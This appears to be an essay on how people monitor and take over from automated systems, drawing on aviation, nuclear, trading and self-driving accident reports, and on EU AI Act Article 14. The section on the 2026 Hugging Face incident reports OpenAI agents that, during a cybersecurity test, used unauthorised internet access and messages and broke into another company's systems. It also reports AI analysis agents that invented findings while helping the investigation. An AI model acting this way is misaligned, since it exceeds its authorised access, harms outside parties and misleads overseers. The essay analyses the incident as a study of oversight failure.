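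Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of workers who used AI had experienced brain fry at some point, and that people overseeing several tools or agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development, 16% in IT and around 9% among managers and leaders. Many managers may not oversee any agents, so their low rate does not mean that they cope better with agents. The IT rate may not apply to security analysts, whose work often resembles responding to alarms.

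Workers who did a lot of overseeing reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little, according to the news aggregator Particle.news's summary of the survey, *'AI Brain Fry' Emerges as Oversight of Multiple AI Tools Hits a Productivity Ceiling*. Workers felt more productive with a second and third tool, but less productive with more than three. *Harvard Study Flags 'AI Brain Fry'* adds that people with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than those without it.

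The limit of three tools is a poor basis for a staffing rule because it is based on how productive people felt. It also doesn't account for how often each tool needs attention. Three agents that each need attention every five minutes are harder to supervise than six that report once a day. The errors are self-reported, and exhausted people may remember more of them. Someone who had one bad afternoon and someone who was exhausted for months would also both answer yes when asked if they had ever had brain fry. The survey is good evidence that some people find oversight draining, but weaker evidence of how many tools a person can handle.

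### Felt effort and measured effort

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with the tools. The tools dated from early 2025, and Becker's team has since acknowledged problems with how it selected participants and tasks, so the 19% should not be taken as a current figure. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to estimate productivity from a questionnaire.

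Developers seem to judge their own understanding somewhat better. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, rating one's understanding one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with spending about 20% less time per planted error. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings saw no difference between their own code and the chatbot's. The students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues recognised that they understood less with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy.

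Low effort may even be a warning sign. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found that students with ChatGPT scored 89% on coding tasks, against 69% for students without it, and their reported mental effort rose less from task to task. But they remembered less of the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). Bergh also found no significant difference between the groups in how pupil size and heart-rate variability changed, but lost so much of the data that this is weak evidence either way.

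People can also act differently from how they say they will. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had eight chess players share each move with an AI and choose whether to pick the type of piece or make the move. Only three acted as they had said beforehand they would. The players' gaze was more scattered before they switched roles, which may indicate harder thinking. An agent could perhaps use such signals to offer a summary before the person takes over, but eight chess players are too few to show whether this would work for programmers.

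## Investigation reports: what failed when people had to take over

Accident investigators can sometimes trace how a misunderstanding developed from one minute to the next, because they have recordings of what the machine did and what people said. They usually have to infer what people believed from their words and actions. A survey can show that many developers struggle to follow an agent's work, but it can't provide this minute-by-minute account.

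### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator.

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

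| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds, and the pilot on the right says he has the controls |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The pilot on the left says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 s | He reads out system messages in a disorganised way |
| 31 s | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 45 s | He starts calling the captain |
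| 46 s | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain comes back |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The autopilot alarm was much easier to notice than the wrong speed readings, so the pilots knew something had happened but not what. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees within two seconds. The pilot on the right, who was flying, moved his sidestick almost from one stop to the other to level the wings. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

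Both co-pilots soon noticed that the speeds were wrong. There was a procedure for unreliable speeds, and both had practised for the problem in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise had not included the messages that now filled their screen, none of which showed that airspeed was the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.

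The pilot in the left seat tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another source of data. The original source was about to recover, so the change kept the wrong speed on the display for longer. Meanwhile, another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and nobody silenced it.

Neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. According to the BEA, they may not have taken it in, or they may have heard it and thought it was false. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced the thrust and later said he had the impression of speed. He may also have believed that this type of aircraft could not stall. The flight director had come back on and was indicating that he should raise the nose. He mixed responses to two opposite problems, setting full thrust at one moment and idle at another, but mostly kept the nose up.

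The warning then became misleading. Just after the captain returned, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, as he needed to, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. The captain had less than three minutes to make sense of this in a noisy cockpit with two confused colleagues, while the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet a minute.

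### How much startle explains

The BEA attributes the pilot's excessive first inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". It adds that the pilots had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, and that the controls responded in an unfamiliar way. Startle and shock are a reasonable inference from the timing and size of the inputs, but nobody measured the pilot's heart rate or asked him what he felt.

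Startle explains the pilot's later inputs less well. The investigators found it much harder to understand why he kept pulling the nose up than why he did so at first. Possible reasons they gave include his concentration on levelling the wings, his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, and a lack of spare mental capacity. In experiments on startle, the longest disruption to thinking was about a minute. The continuous stall warning began less than a minute after the startle, but the aircraft did not hit the sea for another three and a half minutes. A wrong understanding of the situation, or none at all, better explains those last minutes.

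A startled pilot may not remember what he did. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight in 2011 on which an overspeed warning surprised the crew. One pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled his sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back over six seconds. The flight recorder captured this, but he told investigators afterwards that he did not remember doing it, so his account alone would have left out the most important action.

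The BEA also compared the crew with others that had lost their speed readings in cruise. Almost all those that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none seems to have carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. This makes it hard to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots. Since other crews also doubted the warning, the climb probably explains more of why this flight ended differently.

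### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident, which influenced Bainbridge's generation, began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when pumps supplying water to the Pennsylvania plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

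The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the control system had told the valve to open or close. According to the President's Commission on the accident, which reported later that year, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Under the alarm guidance that industry later adopted, more than 100 alarms would be excessive even for the first ten minutes after a major upset.

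Emergency pumps had automatically started adding water. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and their training had taught them not to let it fill. They concluded there was too much water and cut the emergency flow. The reactor core was losing water, but no instrument showed them directly how much still covered it.

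The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes before someone stopped it by shutting a backup valve. A supervisor who had recently arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve. He may have found it easier to question the assumption that it was closed because he had not spent two hours using that assumption to explain every new reading. The captain of Air France 447 also came to the problem fresh, but he had less than three minutes to deal with it. A newcomer is probably most useful when the people already there can keep the process stable while the newcomer investigates.

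### Why the crew of Qantas 32 coped

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic, electrical and control systems. The crew heard two loud bangs and then received dozens of messages, many with a checklist to carry out. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its 2013 final report that the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the first set.

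The crew could take 50 minutes because the aircraft was still flying steadily. Immediately after the bangs, the captain had the autopilot hold the height and direction, and it stayed on. The crew checked that they had enough fuel, asked air traffic control for somewhere to circle near the airport, and only then turned to the messages. They used their judgement in following the checklists. For example, they decided against transferring more fuel because they did not know how badly the damage had affected the fuel system.

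The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he had stopped trying to track every failure and instead asked what still worked. This made the problem much simpler, because a crew needs only a few working systems to land. Before the approach, the crew tested how the aircraft handled at lower speeds. They landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst, and nobody was hurt.

The crew also had several advantages that had little to do with skill. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three, because two senior captains were on board to carry out checks. It was daytime, their speed readings were usable, and they knew from the start that an engine had failed. We therefore can't tell from this case how much their method contributed, but it does show that people can survive getting many messages at once if they can keep the machine stable without first understanding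 every message. On Air France 447, the automation that could have kept the aircraft stable had switched itself off, and one pilot began diagnosing the fault before the other had the aircraft under control.

### How quickly Boeing assumed pilots would respond

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. On both flights, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

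During certification, Boeing considered that MCAS might operate when it should not. Boeing assumed pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the controls, and use a known procedure to cut electrical power to the motor that moves the tail. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

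When Landman and colleagues surprised airline pilots with a stall, the pilots took about four seconds on average to make a first control input, so four seconds is a short time for a surprised person.

The US National Transportation Safety Board also objected in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement caused by a failed sensor but not the failure's other effects. On the accident flights, the failure also made the two pilots' speed and height readings disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The pilots had to work out which of these problems to deal with first. Boeing could therefore infer little from an assumption based on one clear fault about how quickly pilots would recognise that fault among several alerts.

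The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand, and they crashed after restoring the power. They had recognised the right procedure, but it became harder to carry out with every second. The time allowed for pilots to respond should therefore cover the whole recovery.

The BEA had noticed a similar assumption about stall warnings years earlier. Designers expected pilots to respond within a few seconds, although most pilots would encounter one only a few times in their careers, if at all.

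### Knight Capital: searching while the system runs

People in organisations also have to take over from machines, and delay may cost money. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automatic order system sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

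Knight had installed new code on its order system a few days earlier, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, orders meant for the new code activated an old function on that server. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003, and a later change had left it unable to shut off once an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

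Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., the firm's computers sent them 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the order system and the old function. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them that morning.

Senior staff saw large holdings of shares building up as soon as the market opened and knew something was badly wrong. But the holdings appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The main monitoring tool was little help because it didn't show each account's limits or raise an alarm when an account exceeded them, and with so many trades its figures were late and inaccurate.

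The technology team looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then also began to run the old function, and the system sent even more orders. The team presumably suspected the new code because it was the latest change. That is often a sensible first guess, but testing a wrong guess on a live system can do as much damage as the original fault.

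Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the incident, although part of the loss depended on the prices at which it later closed its positions. It agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). According to the order, Knight had no procedure for guiding staff through a serious incident and needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

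Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' orders, and in the first minutes the staff may have hoped for a quick repair. For these reasons, a company should decide in advance when staff must disconnect. For instance, a rule could require it if an account goes far over its limit and nobody can explain why within two minutes. Koopman gave Waymo similar advice after the San Francisco blackout.

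Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its controls would stop other kinds of wrong orders.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: finding out what happened

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had carried out the attack. The dates here come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

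| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices unauthorised messages and internet access by an agent |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has gained administrator access to a shared software service. They take it offline and make repairs |
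| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

Staff made the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, and neither company could easily have made it alone. Staff had found Hugging Face login credentials in preserved files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

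Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer whose data might be at risk. This was a natural way to interpret the news, and it led OpenAI to look for damage to itself. The late-May observation might have suggested another interpretation, but the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. One pilot can fail to tell the other what he has seen, but in a large company the person who needs the information may not know whom to ask.

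OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged.

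One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need 194 hours, or about 24 working days, not counting time to read the transcripts. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also mistook a recurring word in the messages for a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

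Wijk and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they are less confident in their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident. But they could not have done comparable work in the time they had without AI. An investigator has to decide how far to trust a summary, just as a developer does when taking over from an agent.

Both reports appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had made the connection, and they did not cover everything. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all of their transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*,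 METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

### Comparing the cases

The beliefs in this table are partly inferences, especially for the aircraft that crashed. Lion Air 610 stands for the two 737 MAX accidents.

| Case | What people could see | What they seem to have believed | What they did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Wrong speeds, many messages and a stall warning | Possibly that they were flying too fast | Kept the nose up | 4 min 23 s from the loss of the autopilot to impact |
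| Three Mile Island | More than 100 alarms and a misleading valve light | The valve was closed and there was too much water | Reduced the emergency cooling | 2 h 22 min to stop the leak |
| Qantas 32 | A failed engine and dozens of messages | The aircraft was damaged but could still fly | Kept it steady, then worked through the messages | About 1 h 45 min to landing |
| Lion Air 610 | A stall warning, conflicting readings and repeated nose-down movements | Unclear | Corrected the movements but did not cut the motor's power | About 12 min from take-off to impact |
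| Knight Capital | Unexplained holdings and late figures | Probably that the new code was faulty | Removed the code from the servers where it worked | About 45 min to stop the orders |
| OpenAI | Separate alerts over several weeks | Each problem was contained | Made repairs and resumed testing | 7 days from the end of the attack to the link with its agents |

More time did not always lead to better understanding. The operators at Three Mile Island had far longer than the pilots of Air France 447, but they spent it acting on a wrong belief, which the valve light seemed to confirm. Extra time helps most when people use it to look for evidence against their first explanation. A display can make this easier by showing what a valve or control surface is doing instead of what the computer has told it to do.

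Unlike the pilots, the companies also had a way to make the situation safer without first understanding the fault. Knight could have disconnected its order system, and OpenAI could have kept its tests switched off after 5 July. Bainbridge's advice to shut down whenever doing so is simple and loses little fits the companies well, but the loss seems small only to people who realise how serious the fault might be. A rule to shut down whenever nobody can explain what is happening would avoid that problem, since people usually know when they are confused.

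### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some signals look much clearer than they were at the time. Knight's 97 e-mails were routine messages that staff had learned to ignore. They seem impossible to miss in the regulator's order, which presents them on their own and explains the cause of the fault beside them. It would be fairer to ask how many similar e-mails arrived on an ordinary day and how often one of them mattered.

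The same applies to OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Both descriptions fit the dates. We would need to know what else the staff were dealing with, and how many such alerts had turned out to be harmless, to judge the decision properly. The case against restarting on 7 July is stronger, because by then the staff had found an intruder with administrator access.

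A report's purpose also affects what it covers. The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, so it could ask why the pilots' actions made sense to them. The SEC had to establish whether Knight had broken a rule about controls. Its order therefore covers missing procedures in detail but includes little about what the technology team thought. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings. OpenAI was writing about its own failure. It could also remove confidential information from the outside team's report, although the team said that, except where noted, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions.

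Even very good records have gaps. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck of Air France 447 on the ocean floor. The flight recorder held about 1,300 kinds of measurement, but not the speed displayed to the pilot who was flying. The weather radar picture was also lost. The investigators had to reconstruct what he saw, and could only offer several possible reasons for what he did.

A more basic limitation is that investigators seldom study takeovers that go well. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor, which allowed them to fly on to Jakarta. Their written report mentioned neither the stall warning nor cutting the power. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 1977, operators closed off a leak from a stuck relief valve after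 about 20 minutes, but the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island. Qantas 32 is an unusual case of a well-documented success, but investigators examined it fully because an engine had burst, not because the crew had coped.

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing successes matter. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 takeovers end in an accident, and that investigators find signs of startle in eight of the ten. If 300 of the 1,000 people were startled, 2.7% of them had an accident, compared with 0.3% of the others, so startle was dangerous. If 800 were startled, the accident rate was 1% in both groups, so startle made no difference. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases, so investigators couldn't use them alone to tell whether startle was dangerous.

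Accident reports alone therefore cannot show which causes matter most. The BEA partly addressed this by studying crews who had lost their speed readings and landed safely. Companies could do the same more regularly by picking a random sample of uneventful takeovers and asking people soon afterwards what they saw and believed. Airlines already record most of what happens on every flight, and a firm that uses AI agents can store their logs, so the interviews would be the main extra work.

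## After the event: distress, blame and legal responsibility

Investigation reports usually explain an accident but contain little about what happened afterward to the people at the controls. For two of these people, the aftermath is unusually well documented. Kevin Sullivan, an airline captain, took back control of his aircraft and landed it. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising an Uber test car, did not take over in time, and a pedestrian died.

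### The captain of Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings to other systems. The autopilot disconnected. Five seconds later, stall and overspeed warnings sounded together, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *The untold story of QF72*. The crew had to work out whether the aircraft was too slow, too fast or neither.

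ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, found that most of the warnings were false. About two minutes after the fault began, the flight computers pushed the nose down. When a reading of the airflow angle jumped, the computers normally used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, but this method failed when jumps came 1.2 seconds apart. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

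Sullivan pulled back hard on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for almost two seconds in the first dive and for longer in the second (Flight Safety Australia, *Beast in the machine*, 2025). The autopilot had returned control to him, but the flight computers could still override his inputs. He told AIN (2017), an aviation news service, that the startle came after the first dive, and that messages appeared and vanished before the crew could work out what was wrong. They landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their response "timely and appropriate".

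Sullivan was a former US Navy fighter pilot with more than 13,000 flying hours. He flew for another eight years, then stopped when he realised that the trauma would always stay with him, according to RNZ's *Captain Kevin Sullivan* (2019). His experience and official approval had not protected him from it. His account can't show whether the most harm came from the loss of control, the injured passengers or the 50 minutes in which the aircraft might have dived again.

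### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Vasquez was alone in a modified Volvo that was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The table is based on the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

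| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The software detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 s | The car comes out of a bend, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 s | She begins to steer |

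The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. By then it could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake just to make a crash less severe.

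Even prepared test drivers need about a second to respond, so an operator who waited for the software to recognise the danger would have had almost no time to act. Vasquez had to notice a failure the car gave no warning of, and the NTSB concluded that she probably could have. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. In a test at the site four days later, a police officer in the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

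Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for nearly a third of the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to watch a reliable machine less carefully.

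About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

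Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. According to an Associated Press report carried by LAist, she pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. An Arizona prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Because Vasquez accepted a plea agreement, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

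### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the Tempe crash as an example in arguing that a person near an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over the system. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed, managed and regulated it.

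Her argument is strongest on aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. An autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned, even if people generally handle that kind of handback badly. Giving drivers a fixed time to take over could create the same problem, though the automatic stop in UN Regulation No. 157 reduces it.

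Elish also examines press coverage. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. A month later, the Associated Press mentioned only at the end of a report that control rooms were often poorly designed. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault.

By contrast, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not tell from the machine that anything was wrong, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish infers that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public before anyone has investigated it.

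Elish chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. She also says that her subject is public perception, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The pilots of Qantas 72 escaped blame even though the event became public immediately, perhaps because the aircraft landed and the computer fault was obvious.

The main reply is that an operator who accepts a duty to watch can rightly be held to it. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the software in control. Uber banned phones at the wheel, and its training covered pedestrians crossing mid-block. Streaming a show is a choice, unlike a lapse of attention after twenty dull minutes or the mistakes the Air France 447 pilots made while trying to save their aircraft. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society cannot hold a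 machine to account.

This reply is convincing about Vasquez, but it does not excuse Uber. People are poor monitors, as Bainbridge warned, and the NTSB notes that they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A company that relies on one person to watch therefore has good reason to expect lapses and check for them. Uber can be held more responsible without holding Vasquez less responsible.

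Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and could have checked its own recordings to see how Vasquez's colleagues behaved. Her conduct was mainly a personal breach of duty if nearly all of them kept their eyes on the road, but the job or its supervision was probably at fault as well if many used their phones. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds.

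### How common is lasting distress?

The best-known surveys of distress after incidents come from hospitals, where researchers call staff who suffer after harming a patient "second victims". Waterman, Garbutt and colleagues surveyed 3,171 doctors for *The emotional impact of medical errors on practicing physicians in the United States and Canada* (2007). After errors, 61% became more anxious about making another, 44% lost confidence and 42% had trouble sleeping. A third of the doctors who had only been involved in near misses also reported more stress, which suggests that a takeover can be distressing even when it prevents harm.

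*Psychological and Psychosomatic Symptoms of Second Victims of Adverse Events* (Busch, Moretti and colleagues, 2020) combined 18 studies of 11,649 health workers. About 81% reported troubling memories and 51% guilt. A troubling memory may fade in a week, and people who were badly affected may be more willing to answer, so these figures do not mean that most of the workers developed a disorder.

Both studies cover medical errors and harmful events of any kind, and neither isolates cases in which someone had to take over from a machine. They are only a rough guide to distress among pilots and air traffic controllers. Automation might worsen distress if people feel responsible for something they couldn't control, or ease it if they can reasonably blame the machine. Sullivan's case fits the first possibility, but one case can't settle the question. Some developers report self-doubt when supervising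 AI agents, but it arises in everyday work, so it isn't evidence about distress after an incident.

### What support can do

After a frightening event, employers often offer a debriefing, in which people go over what happened and how they felt. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), a review of 15 trials, found that a single individual session neither prevented the disorder nor reduced distress. In one of the trials, with 133 burn patients, 26% of those who had a debriefing had the disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who did not. The debriefed patients had more severe burns to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

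Group sessions have done no better at preventing trauma symptoms. Adler, Litz and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned groups of US peacekeepers, 952 people in all, to a debriefing, a class on stress or neither, and found no clear difference in recovery. Few of these people had been operating machines, but there is little reason to expect a compulsory session to work better for a pilot. A technical debriefing about what the aircraft did may still be worthwhile, because it can correct a mistaken belief about what went wrong.

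In peer support, trained colleagues listen, check on the person over time and suggest professional help if needed. Greenberg, Langston and colleagues (2010) tested one such scheme on 12 Royal Navy warships and found no significant effect on mental health or the stigma of seeking help. This is weak evidence against peer support after a serious accident, because most of the crews were not recovering from one. Only 10% of the doctors surveyed by Waterman and colleagues agreed that health organisations supported them adequately after errors. Offering voluntary support and following people up for months therefore seems sensible, as long as employers do not assume that it prevents trauma.

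### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act deals with the overseer's position before anything goes wrong. Under *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The left column of the table summarises what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right column is an interpretation, not part of the law.

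| The overseer must be able to | What this requires in practice |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect problems | Training, and a workload that allows sustained attention |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Training, and examples of output that looks right but is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Information about the particular case, and time to read it |
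| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority, an alternative, and time before the output takes effect |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A working control, and a safe state to stop in |

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

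Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own EU legislation, so Article 14 would not have applied directly to either case above. A coding agent that edits a shop's website would not normally count as high-risk, but software that ranks job applicants generally would.

An overseer without time or information can meet only some of these expectations. Stopping a system takes the least understanding. A manager can suspend software that ranks applicants without knowing why its scores look odd, and the applicants only have to wait. Sullivan could not do the same, because an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. Overriding a single decision takes much more understanding, because the overseer has to know what the system based it on and what a better decision would be.

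Article 14 sets no minimum time for any of this and no limit on how many systems or decisions one person may oversee. It does require oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and regulators could reasonably interpret this as including enough time. The Act's explanatory recitals, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, add that overseers need competence, training and authority, and that systems should help them decide if, when and how to intervene. The article's only numerical safeguard is that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

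*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in objecting that there is no evidence that such oversight works. Attentive people do catch failures when they have a few seconds and a clear view, as the NTSB assumed in its estimate for Tempe. But the objection is fair for the duty to remain aware of over-reliance, because knowing that people tend to trust machines too much does not keep anyone alert for a whole shift.

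A company could test whether its overseers can do the job. It would introduce realistic failures without warning while ordinary trained staff handle their usual workload, and count how many notice and stop the system before it does harm. If most fail, the company should change the system or the job.

The test results would also matter after an accident. Article 14 places its design duty on the company that provides the system, not on the individual overseer, so a provider would find it hard to blame an overseer for failing to intervene in time if its own tests had shown that most people could not. If nearly everyone had passed, an overseer who was watching television would have little defence. In cases between these extremes, investigators would need to know what the overseer could see and how long they had to act, so companies should record both.
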